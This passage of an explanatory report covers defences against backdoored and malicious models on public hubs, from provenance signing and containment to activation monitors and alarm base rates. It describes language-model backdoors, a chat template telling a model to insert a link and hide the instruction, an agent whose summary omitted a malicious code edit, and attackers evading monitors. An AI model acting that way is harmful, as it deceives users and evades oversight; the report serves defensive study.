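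Christiano and colleagues have to assume that the trigger is chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it would find it too easy to insert an undetectable backdoor. This assumption is a serious limitation. Someone who publishes a malicious language model chooses the trigger, so the positive results do not directly protect the model's users.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

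Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe another kind of defence, which removes backdoors without detecting them. They compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The method works best when one question can be turned into several random ones. Suppose a program adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to 99, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a randomly chosen 15% of questions. An attacker may have corrupted 37 + 45 in particular. The user picks a random number, say 20, asks for 37 + 20 and 45 − 20, and gets 57 and 25. She then asks for 57 + 25 and gets 82, without ever asking for 37 + 45.

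If the errors are independent, all three answers are correct with probability 0.85³, or about 61%. The user repeats the procedure with other random numbers and takes the most common result, which is soon almost certain to be right. She doesn't need to know whether the program was malicious or which of its answers were wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results when the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They make assumptions about the true answers, not the suspect model, so the defence works even if a malicious developer built the model. But they call their results preliminary evidence for what might work in real systems. Nobody knows how to break a request to summarise a contract into random requests whose answers combine into the right summary, so the method does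 not yet help most users of language models.

A simpler approach is to add random noise to the input and average the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises backdoors that need only small changes to the input, provided the correct answers vary smoothly. An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can design a backdoor that needs larger changes. Adding more noise would block that backdoor too, but it would also make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

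### Why there can be no general certificate

Suppose a company offers to inspect the weights of any model and certify it if it contains no backdoor. If the lattice problems are hard, a company using an efficient inspection must certify clean and backdoored random Fourier feature models at practically the same rate. Otherwise, it could use the inspection to solve those problems. If it almost never certifies a backdoored model of this kind, it must also refuse almost every clean one, so no efficient inspection can classify every model correctly.

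Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues go further, writing that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems show this only for backdoors built in particular ways. They expect that attackers who poison the training data would probably fail to make their backdoors undetectable, because statistical methods can find traces of the poisoning. The weight audits described earlier found many such backdoors.

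None of the incidents described so far involved a cryptographic backdoor. That is only weak evidence that nobody uses them, since a successful one would be very hard to notice. But attackers currently have little reason to use one when much simpler methods often go undetected for months.

Narrower certificates remain possible, such as the proof described earlier that users' requests in a batch do not affect each other. A hub could also certify only models whose designs its tools can analyse, and refuse obfuscated networks. This policy would reject some harmless models, but the proofs that some backdoors are undetectable do not rule it out.

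## The case for checking origin and limiting damage

If no inspection can clear every model, users can still protect themselves without recognising malicious logic, by accepting only models whose origin they can verify and by restricting what a model can do once it runs.

Checking a model's origin is most useful when an audit is least likely to find a backdoor. If a bank loads only unchanged files from a developer it trusts, it won't load an impostor's upload, even if the backdoor in it is undetectable. The check works equally well for weights, architecture code and chat templates, because it compares files without interpreting them.

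Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) that hubs urgently need such checks. They point to researchers who found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts, and to maintainers who can each change hundreds of models. They aim to make tampering visible because they consider it difficult, if not impossible, to prevent this kind of attack by technical means, since the security community has never managed to stop malware or impersonation.

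### What a hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. It changes if anyone alters even a single weight, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A user whose download has the expected hash can therefore be confident that it is the expected file.

A model is usually a whole folder, so the signing library by Meiklejohn and colleagues hashes all its files and subfolders in alphabetical order. It splits large files into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, normally of 1 GB, so that a computer can process several at once. It then hashes the list of results, where the sign ‖ means that one string follows another:

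H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ))

On a server with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing the 30 GB of Llama 3.1 8B took 1.5 seconds. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test, took about 32 minutes, partly because its 2.3 TB of files did not fit into the server's memory. The signature accounted for less than a second in each case. These times are a good answer to the objection that signing is too slow, although an ordinary computer would need longer.

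A hash is only as trustworthy as the source of the expected value. Tanveer points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not show that the file is harmless. An attacker who controls a model page can replace both the file and its published hash.

### What a signature and a public log add

If the publisher digitally signs the file's hash, an attacker who replaces the file can calculate a new hash but cannot sign it without the publisher's secret key.

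However, users have to know which public key is hers, and she has to keep the secret key safe for years. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, removes most of this work by linking each signature to an online account. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the procedure for a model:

1. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token that confirms her identity.
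2. Her computer creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to her account. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
4. Her computer signs the model's hash with the secret key.
5. It sends the hash, certificate and signature to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change old ones. She no longer needs the secret key.
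6. She publishes the signature next to the model, together with a proof that the log contains it.

To verify the model, a user runs a program that recalculates the hash and checks the signature. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, she also has to enter the signer's expected identity and login provider.

The proof in the last step stays short even when the log is huge. Rekor combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash remains. For four entries, this final hash is

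H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

Rekor can prove that h₁ is in the log by supplying only h₂ and H(h₃ ‖ h₄), from which anyone can recalculate the final hash. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes.

The log makes it harder to attack a single victim. An attacker who wants to give one company a special version of a model would have to enter it in a public log, where the real publisher can search for signatures she did not make. Website certificates have worked this way since an attack on the certificate company DigiNotar in 2011. A false certificate can still be issued, but the website's owner can find it in the log.

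### Records of training and bills of materials

A signature shows that an account approved certain files, but not how the model was made. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that nothing on a hub indicates whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

*Atlas* (2025) proposes signed records for every stage of a model's development. Software monitors the work and records the training settings and any changes to the dataset and weights. It signs these records and adds them to a public log, so a user can follow the chain from the data to the finished model. If nobody has tampered with the monitoring software, the chain shows which inputs produced the model, but not whether they were harmless. The record would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can hide a backdoor in them.

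A mathematical proof of correct training would remove the need to trust the monitoring software. Some of these proofs keep the training data secret, but Meiklejohn and colleagues report that none is yet practical for large models. They suggest a more modest step, in which the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list of training data. The developer can later prove that a particular item is or is not on the list without revealing the rest. A company could then ask whether the list contains a dataset known to be poisoned. The commitment does not show that the developer trained on that list.

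An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model. *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models* (2021) proposes that it cover data sources, other components and the human work involved. If someone finds a fault in one of the data sources, users can look up which models depend on it. This is useful when developers are honest, but a malicious publisher can leave a poisoned dataset off the list.

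### How many models are signed, and who checks

Hugging Face lets publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but publishers do this for fewer than 2% of its models. Meiklejohn and colleagues take the figure from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so it does not include signatures made with newer tools.

Adoption has progressed elsewhere. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a common specification for signing models and its integration into two hubs, NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but companies that download them still have to set up the signature check themselves. On Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, a tool from Red Hat automatically verifies the model's signature before a program that the operator has marked can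 start.

Signatures protect only users who check them, and the evidence suggests that users often don't. In the study of flagged models in public code, Nguyen and colleagues found no recurring pattern that included checking a model's origin.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that optional signing rarely catches on. The Python Package Index, the main hub for Python software, let developers upload signatures, but few did, and many of those signatures could not be verified. The index eventually dropped the feature. Maven Central, a hub for Java packages, requires a signature for every package. Meiklejohn and colleagues want model hubs to both sign uploads by default and check the signatures, which would spare users most of the effort.

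So far, much of the pressure to check models' origin comes from industry. Google (2023) recommended Sigstore for models, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry coalition CoSAI, calls signing a foundational concept. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, describes how to record a model's history, but it is an individual proposal, not a standard. None of these documents obliges a hub to require signatures. Meiklejohn and colleagues also cite existing and proposed regulation in the US and the EU as evidence of demand for transparency, although much of the public scrutiny they describe concerns training data.

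### What a valid signature does not rule out

Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a signature gives the user no information about what a model does. A trusted developer may have unknowingly trained on poisoned data, and a malicious developer can sign a backdoored model.

An impersonator can also sign a model, but only from their own account. The publisher of the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter could have attached a valid signature from Open-OSS. A user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the model, but one who only looked for a "verified" badge might have felt safer than with an unsigned model.

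An attacker who takes over a publisher's login account can obtain a valid certificate in the publisher's name. This leaves an entry in the log, but the entry helps only if the publisher monitors the log and warns users in time. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that hubs could act as the login provider and confirm publishers' identities themselves, which would make signing almost effortless. But someone who broke into the hub might then be able to replace a model and sign the replacement.

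The signature also has to cover the whole folder. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves the weights unchanged but adds a modified wrapper (the program code around the model) and metadata. A signature for the weights alone would still be valid. The signing library by Meiklejohn and colleagues avoids this problem when the publisher signs the complete folder.

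### Why compressed copies break the chain

Any change to a model changes its hash, so the developer's signature does not cover fine-tuned, merged or compressed copies. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature only shows who made it. A volunteer could swap in backdoored weights and give them a valid signature.

To check a compressed copy, a user would have to compress the signed original again and compare the hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained a suitable file. None of these provided all the information needed. The full-precision weights and any calibration data were available for 148, but no file or model card recorded the complete build environment, including the compiler and its arithmetic settings, and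 GGUF has no field for this information.

Such settings matter because computers round their results. Suppose a program calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 with three significant digits. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it multiplies and subtracts in one step, it gets 0.0088. During compression, such a small difference can change the scaling factor chosen for a block of weights, so two honest volunteers can produce different files from the same original.

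Despite the result of 0 out of 198, some of these files can be reproduced when the missing details are supplied. Liu and Tsai tried this with four repositories that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tested. After adding the missing arithmetic setting and, for some models, the exact compression method for each part of the network, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on an x86 processor, the type found in most PCs, and five of eight on an ARM processor.

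The remedy seems to have little effect on model quality. With one particular compiler setting, all the tested platforms produced identical files, and the model's prediction error (its perplexity) rose by only 0.06%. Publishers would also have to share their calibration data and record how they compressed the model. Such habits can take a long time to spread. The Debian project, which maintains a version of Linux, needed about a decade to make more than 96% of its packages reproducible.

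Reproducing the file would expose a volunteer who tampered with the weights during compression, but not a malicious original, because compressing that original honestly gives the same harmful file. The attack in *Mind the Gap*, which activates only after compression, would therefore pass the check.

### Inferring a model's ancestry from its weights

When a model has no signed record of its origin, its weights can still provide evidence. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit (April 2026) is one tool that infers a model's ancestry from its weights.

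The approach can work because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly. One way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For an original with weights (0.8, −0.3, 0.5) and a fine-tuned copy with weights (0.7, −0.3, 0.6), it is about 0.99. Two unrelated lists of a million random numbers would normally score within 0.002 of zero. A high score is therefore strong evidence that the models are related, but a low score is less conclusive because someone may have rearranged the network.

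An ancestry check can reveal that a supposedly new model is a copy, or that it descends from one with a known backdoor, but it can't show that the model is harmless. One of Tanveer's backdoored models differs from the original Phi-2 in about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion weights (0.0002%). A tool that correctly identified it as a descendant of Phi-2 could falsely reassure the user.

### The breach at Hugging Face

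In July 2026 an intruder broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure, which raised the question of whether the models on the hub were still genuine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications it hosts for users). Alger (2026) also quotes the company describing its container images and published software packages as "verified clean".

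The company's notice is worded more strongly for the software than for the models. A search may turn up no evidence either because nothing happened or because the traces are missing, and the company did not explain in the notice how it checked millions of models. But this was a first notice, issued within days of the attack, so caution was appropriate.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had been involved, and that Hugging Face later published a 23-page report. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach dates the company's technical reconstruction to 27 July and writes that it added a timeline and findings on internal access and customer content.

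For most models, users had to rely on Hugging Face's word. If a publisher had signed a model with a key or account outside the hub, anyone could have checked the files independently, but very few models were signed. Users could also have compared a new download's hash with one they had recorded before the attack, but few users have reason to record hashes in advance.

### Isolation, blocked networks and least privilege

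Checking origin fails if a trusted publisher is malicious, careless or hacked. Containment still limits the damage, because it restricts what the model can do, whoever made it.

Isolation means running the model in a container or virtual machine, which separates it from the rest of the computer. Blocking network access prevents programs running there from contacting other computers. Least privilege means giving the model and the programs around it only the access they need. The following table assumes that each measure works as intended.

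| Harm | Isolation | Blocked network | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware steals saved passwords | Stops it if the passwords are outside | Stops it from sending them | Stops it if it cannot read them |
| Malware fetches another program | Limits the damage | Stops it | Limits the damage |
| An agent sends card details to an attacker | No effect once it has the details | Stops it if only approved sites are allowed | Stops it if the agent never gets the details |
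| An agent adds a malicious line to an application | No effect on the finished application | No effect if the line is in the answer | No effect if the agent has to edit that code |
| The model gives a false answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Containment works well against ordinary malware. The loader in the fake Privacy Filter had to fetch a command from the internet, so it would have failed on a computer without a connection. Many models can run without internet access, so their users lose little by blocking it.

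Agents are harder to contain because they need access to be useful. Tanveer stresses that a model only produces text, even when that text is a command. The surrounding software can carry out the command, reject it, or ask the user first. But in the OpenHands experiment described earlier, the agent was supposed to edit the application, and its summary did not mention the malicious line. A user who approved the edit based on that summary would have let the attack through.

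Isolation can also fail when users run a model's output outside the isolated environment. In the November 2026 campaign, it would not have protected anyone who copied the PowerShell command from the model's replies and ran it on their normal system.

Langford and colleagues assume that the victim runs the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment). The attacker cannot take over the computer but can still make the camera system report the wrong licence plate. The sandbox does not prevent this, because reporting a plate is normal output for the system, even when the plate is wrong.

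### Layers that distort the trigger

Two defences against architectural backdoors act on the model's internal computation. In one, which Langford and colleagues call architectural sandboxing, the user places trainable layers around the untrusted network. The first of these layers changes the input before it reaches the backdoor's fixed detector, and the attacker cannot know that layer's weights in advance.

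Suppose the detector looks for a bright pixel next to a dark one, stored as (1, 0). The user's layer calculates two new numbers from the pixels p and q:

0.6p + 0.3q and −0.2p + 0.9q

The trigger now arrives as (0.6, −0.2), so a detector built to detect (1, 0) misses it. A trainable layer after the network can also mix its outputs, so that the attacker no longer knows which output represents which class. The user does not need to know that there is a backdoor.

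The protection depends on how much the added layers change the data. If the first added layer passed the pixels on almost unchanged, the detector would still work. The defence suits people who train a network themselves, as the victims do in the scenario that Langford and colleagues study. Someone who downloads a finished model would have to train it further, because its weights were fitted to the original input. For a large language model, that could cost more than most users can afford, and the defence would not affect a backdoor in the chat template.

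### Monitoring the model's internal states

Briglia and colleagues built a monitor to detect their own backdoor in vision-language models. The monitor checks the internal calculations as the model processes each input and raises an alarm if they look unusual.

Normally, the numbers in a model change only gradually from one layer to the next. The backdoor adds a stored list of numbers at one layer, which causes a sudden jump. The monitor measures the cosine similarity between the states φ of neighbouring layers:

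ψ(x) = [cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_{L−1}, φ_L)]

In the earlier example with two numbers, if one layer produces (1.8, 1.1) and the next produces (2, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.996. When the trigger is present, the backdoor changes the second state to (−1, 5), and the similarity drops to 0.34.

The researchers recorded these values for ordinary inputs and used them to train an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers. It repeatedly splits the data at random points, and unusual values tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. The user needs a collection of ordinary inputs similar to those her own users will enter. She doesn't need examples of the trigger or a clean copy of the model, because the backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs.

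| | BLIP, image search | Qwen3-VL, refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements per input | 12 | 108 |
| Triggered inputs detected | 1,386 of 1,500 (92.4%) | 500 of 500 (100%) |
| False-positive rate | 9.93% | 2.6% |
| Trigger correctly identified | 1,410 of 1,500 (94.0%) | 499 of 500 (99.8%) |
| Alarm stopped after removing the suspected trigger | 1,318 of 1,500 (87.8%) | 491 of 500 (98.2%) |

These detection rates are far higher than the human reviewers', who found the same kind of backdoor in one of 28 reviews. The tasks differ, however, because a reviewer can find a backdoor before anyone uses the model, while the monitor can react only once someone enters the trigger. The monitor also raises a false alarm on about one in ten ordinary image searches, which would be a nuisance in a busy service. For the refusals, the 2.6% false-alarm rate comes from 500 clean inputs, so the true rate for similar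 inputs is probably between 1.5% and 4.4%. Unfamiliar kinds of question could cause more false alarms.

Briglia and colleagues point out that an alarm alone does not prove that the model contains a backdoor. The monitor's most useful feature may be that it can trace the alarm to a particular word. An engineer can then try the word in other questions and see whether the model misbehaves each time. If it does, she would have more than a statistical warning to share with other users as evidence.

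The results apply to one type of backdoor, which changes the calculation at a single layer. Briglia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the monitor could weaken the signal by making the change less abrupt. They did not test how well the monitor would detect such a backdoor, or how much less effective the backdoor would be.

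## How rare malicious models are, and what an alarm is worth

Whether a scanner, audit or monitor is worth running depends on how many of its alarms are real, which depends in turn on how common malicious models are. Published figures range from 1 repository in 27 to 1 in 655,000, mainly because they measure different things.

### Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million

The lowest rate comes from the scan that uncovered the November 2026 campaign. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious repositories among all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, or about 1 in 655,000. All five contained GGUF files, and the rate among the 226,310 GGUF repositories reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) was about 1 in 45,000.

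The tool that Düzgün published with the results looks for suspicious chat templates and for data hidden in GGUF files. It doesn't run the model, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights.

The count also covers only one hub on one day, 26 November. It leaves out malicious models that Hugging Face had already removed, such as the fake Privacy Filter from May. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but that Ollama's model library still offered an exact copy of one of the files.

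KIberblick dates the uploads of the two models with hidden malware to 22 and 24 November, about a week later than the Japanese summary cited earlier does. If that is right, their templates were harmless for only two to four days. A scan on 25 November that checked only templates would still have missed both models, because the templates were not yet malicious.

Düzgün's count of five would have risen to at least 206 a few days later if it had included model repositories used for spam. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign, most active on 29 and 30 November, in which JFrog found 3,501 malicious Spaces and at least 201 model repositories. But some of these repositories contained only a fake page and others were empty, so a user could not have loaded a malicious model from them.

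### 352,000 issues are not 352,000 attacks

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, almost seven per model. If each flagged model had its own repository, the scanner flagged about 1 repository in 27.

Protect AI treats a file's ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. This rule is reasonable for a company deciding which files to allow on its computers, but it does not show how many publishers meant harm. Yet The Next Web (2026) wrote that the problem of malicious models had "scaled" and immediately cited the 352,000 issues.

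In an earlier count, Protect AI found 3,354 models, out of more than 400,000, that used functions capable of running arbitrary code. Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) changed the meaning of this count in the same way, reporting that the models "had malicious code".

JFrog (2025) examined all the models that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" on Hugging Face and judged more than 96% of them false positives. JFrog was promoting its own scanner, so it had an interest in making the existing ones look bad. But Qin and colleagues also judged that every popular file with this label in their sample was harmless.

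### Counts of harmful behaviour and suspicious templates

Running the models gives a narrower count. The 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found in spring 2026 were among 105,000 recent uploads to Hugging Face, or about 1 in 2,600. Only two were real-world malware, or 1 in 52,500 uploads. By 19 August, they had scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of them real-world malware.

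A search of 40,000 models on ModelScope and Kaggle found no malicious ones. Hugging Face's rate would imply about 16, so the difference is probably not due to chance. But the same rate would imply less than one case of real-world malware, so finding none is little evidence that those hubs are safer in that respect.

Surveys of chat templates also differ in their results. In January 2026, Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reduced the metadata of about 156,000 GGUF models to roughly 50 templates worth inspecting and found nothing malicious. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, so Hodgkinson's filtering may have removed some variants before anyone read them.

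*Canary*, an automated audit of 185,000 GGUF models, lists 24 dangerous templates. Twenty contain code that could attack the computer if the program loading the model is vulnerable, and four change the model's answers. One of these four tells the model to insert a link and keep the instruction secret. It comes from a repository with "test" in its name, so it may have been an experiment. *Canary* claims no false positives, but describes its findings as prompts for review rather than verdicts.

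| What was counted | Found | Examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with "unsafe/suspicious" issues, April 2025 | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 1 in 27 |
| Models with functions that can run arbitrary code, by January 2024 | 3,354 | Over 400,000 models | About 1 in 120 |
| Models that acted harmfully when run, spring 2026 | 41 | 105,000 new models | 1 in 2,600 |
| Real-world malware among these | 2 | 105,000 new models | 1 in 52,500 |
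| Dangerous chat templates, 2026 | 24 | 185,000 GGUF models | 1 in 7,700 |
| Templates among these that change answers | 4 | 185,000 GGUF models | 1 in 46,000 |
| Malicious repositories online on 26 November 2026 | 5 | 3.27 million repositories | 1 in 655,000 |

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of weight backdoors. A poisoned model with a normal template and safetensors weights would have passed all of these checks.

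Current detectors could not easily measure how common backdoored models are. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean models, it will flag 1.00% of a collection without backdoors and 1.01% of a collection in which one model in 10,000 has one. Nobody knows the false-positive rates well enough to interpret such a small difference. Researchers would have to confirm each alarm, for example by recovering the trigger and testing it.

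### From an alarm to a probability

Let p be the share of models that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. The probability that an alarm is real is then

P(malicious | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a weight backdoor, a rate chosen to fall between the rates of harmful models and real-world malware that Ali and Case found. Suppose the detector finds 88% of backdoors, as the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues did in its main test, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models.

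In a collection of a million models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 88 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean models. Of the 10,087 alarms, only 88 (0.87%) are real.

Even the 1% may be optimistic. Bullwinkel and colleagues had no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a detector with a much higher false-positive rate could easily produce the same result. The probability of no false alarm on 13 clean models is (1 − f)¹³, and this falls below 5% only when f exceeds

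1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

The test result is therefore compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 2,400 would be real. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm.

Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* (2026) describes a related scanner that uses a language model to judge whether a skill (an add-on for an AI agent) is malicious. Its false-positive rate on a public test set ranged from 1.2% to 18.67%, depending on the language model used.

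File scanners have already produced mostly false alarms. In Ali and Case's check of 10,000 models, only 1.4% of the models that static scanners flagged were malicious, and JFrog's figure implies that fewer than 4% of the "unsafe" labels were correct.

### When the source is already suspect

The same alarm is much more likely to be correct when there is already good reason to distrust the publisher. All five repositories in the November campaign advertised "uncensored" or similar models. KIberblick reports that one of the two accounts was new and had created twelve empty repositories named after models people expected to be released. Neither sign proves an attack, and many uncensored models are harmless, but together they justify a higher starting probability of malice than for a random model.

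Suppose one in ten models from such sources has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models, the same detector flags 88 of the 100 malicious ones and 9 of the 900 clean ones, so 88 of its 97 alarms (91%) are real. At that rate, the user should reject a flagged model unless someone can explain the alarm.

The following table gives the share of alarms that are real, always with a detection rate of 88%.

| False-positive rate | 1 in 10,000 models malicious | 1 in 100 malicious | 1 in 10 malicious |
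|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 47% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.87% | 47% | 91% |
| 21% | 0.04% | 4% | 32% |

A clean result is less reassuring when the model comes from a suspect source. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector clears 903 of the 1,000 models, and 12 of these, or about 1 in 75, have a backdoor. An unchecked model from the general collection would be far safer, because the assumed rate there was 1 in 10,000.

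An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on. In the first example, it raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.01% to 0.87%, and a user who has an equally good alternative loses little by switching. Investigating takes more effort. At 15 minutes each, the 10,087 alarms would take about 2,500 hours to resolve, or 29 hours for each backdoor found. A hub might consider this acceptable, especially for popular models.

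### Four questions that would settle much of the dispute

People who disagree about how to protect users often make different assumptions about how rare attacks are, whether attackers adapt, what kind of harm matters most, and who pays for the checking.

If weight backdoors are as rare as real-world malware seems to be, auditing every model would mainly produce false alarms. It would make more sense to check the origin of every model and audit only those that are suspect or widely used. If one model in 100 had a backdoor, nearly half of the alarms would be real at a 1% false-positive rate, and the case for routine audits would be strong. To estimate how common backdoors are, researchers could audit a random sample of models and check whether each alarm is real. With a detection rate of 88%, finding no confirmed backdoor in about 34,000 models would mean that the rate is probably below 1 in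 10,000. A second sample should be weighted by downloads, since a backdoor in a popular model matters more. Neither sample could rule out backdoors that the detector cannot find.

These calculations also assume that detection rates measured in a laboratory hold in practice. They may hold as long as attackers ignore the detectors, in which case scanning and auditing are worthwhile. If an adaptive attacker reduced the detection rate from 88% to 10%, a clean result on a model from a suspect source would lower the probability of a backdoor only from 10% to about 9%. Checking where models come from and limiting the damage they can do would then be a better use of effort.

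Some attackers already adapt to file scanners. Ali and Case found several real-world malware samples, one of them packaged in an old format that researchers had shown could get past scanners on hubs. Ali and Case know of no earlier real attack that used this format. There is no comparable evidence that attackers adapt to weight audits, which hubs do not yet appear to run routinely. A public competition could measure how much adaptation weakens a detector by giving attackers full access to it and then testing it on their new models, mixed with many clean ones. Hubs could also compare detection rates on malicious uploads from before and after they introduce a scanner.

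The choice of defence also depends on the kind of harm. If most attackers want to take over computers, safetensors, file scanning and isolation address the main threat, and few users need a weight audit. If manipulated answers cause more damage, these measures don't address the larger problem, and auditing weights, reading templates and checking origin become more important. Twenty of the 24 templates in *Canary* attack the computer, but most searches have looked for code, so this does not show which kind of harm is greater. To find out, organisations could investigate serious errors by deployed models, test whether a trigger caused them, and publish the results alongside malware cases and the damage from each. Reading chat templates would provide part of the answer, and one person could read all 3,130 distinct templates in about 260 hours, at five minutes each.

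The total time needed depends on who does the checking. If 100 people downloaded each flagged model in the earlier example and each investigated the alarm, the investigations would take 250,000 hours instead of 2,500. Scanning and auditing are therefore more practical when done centrally. If users have to do the work, simple origin checks and safe default settings are more realistic.

Hubs and users currently share the work of checking models. Hugging Face has public repositories scanned, but Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that hubs' safeguards frequently shift responsibility to users. KIberblick points out that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, which excludes many language models. A hub could measure how much staff time central checking takes by recording how long each alarm takes to resolve. It could also show different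 warnings to randomly chosen users and count how many still download the model. If most ignored even a clear warning, leaving the decision to users would protect few of them, and the hub would have a stronger reason to block confirmed malicious models itself.
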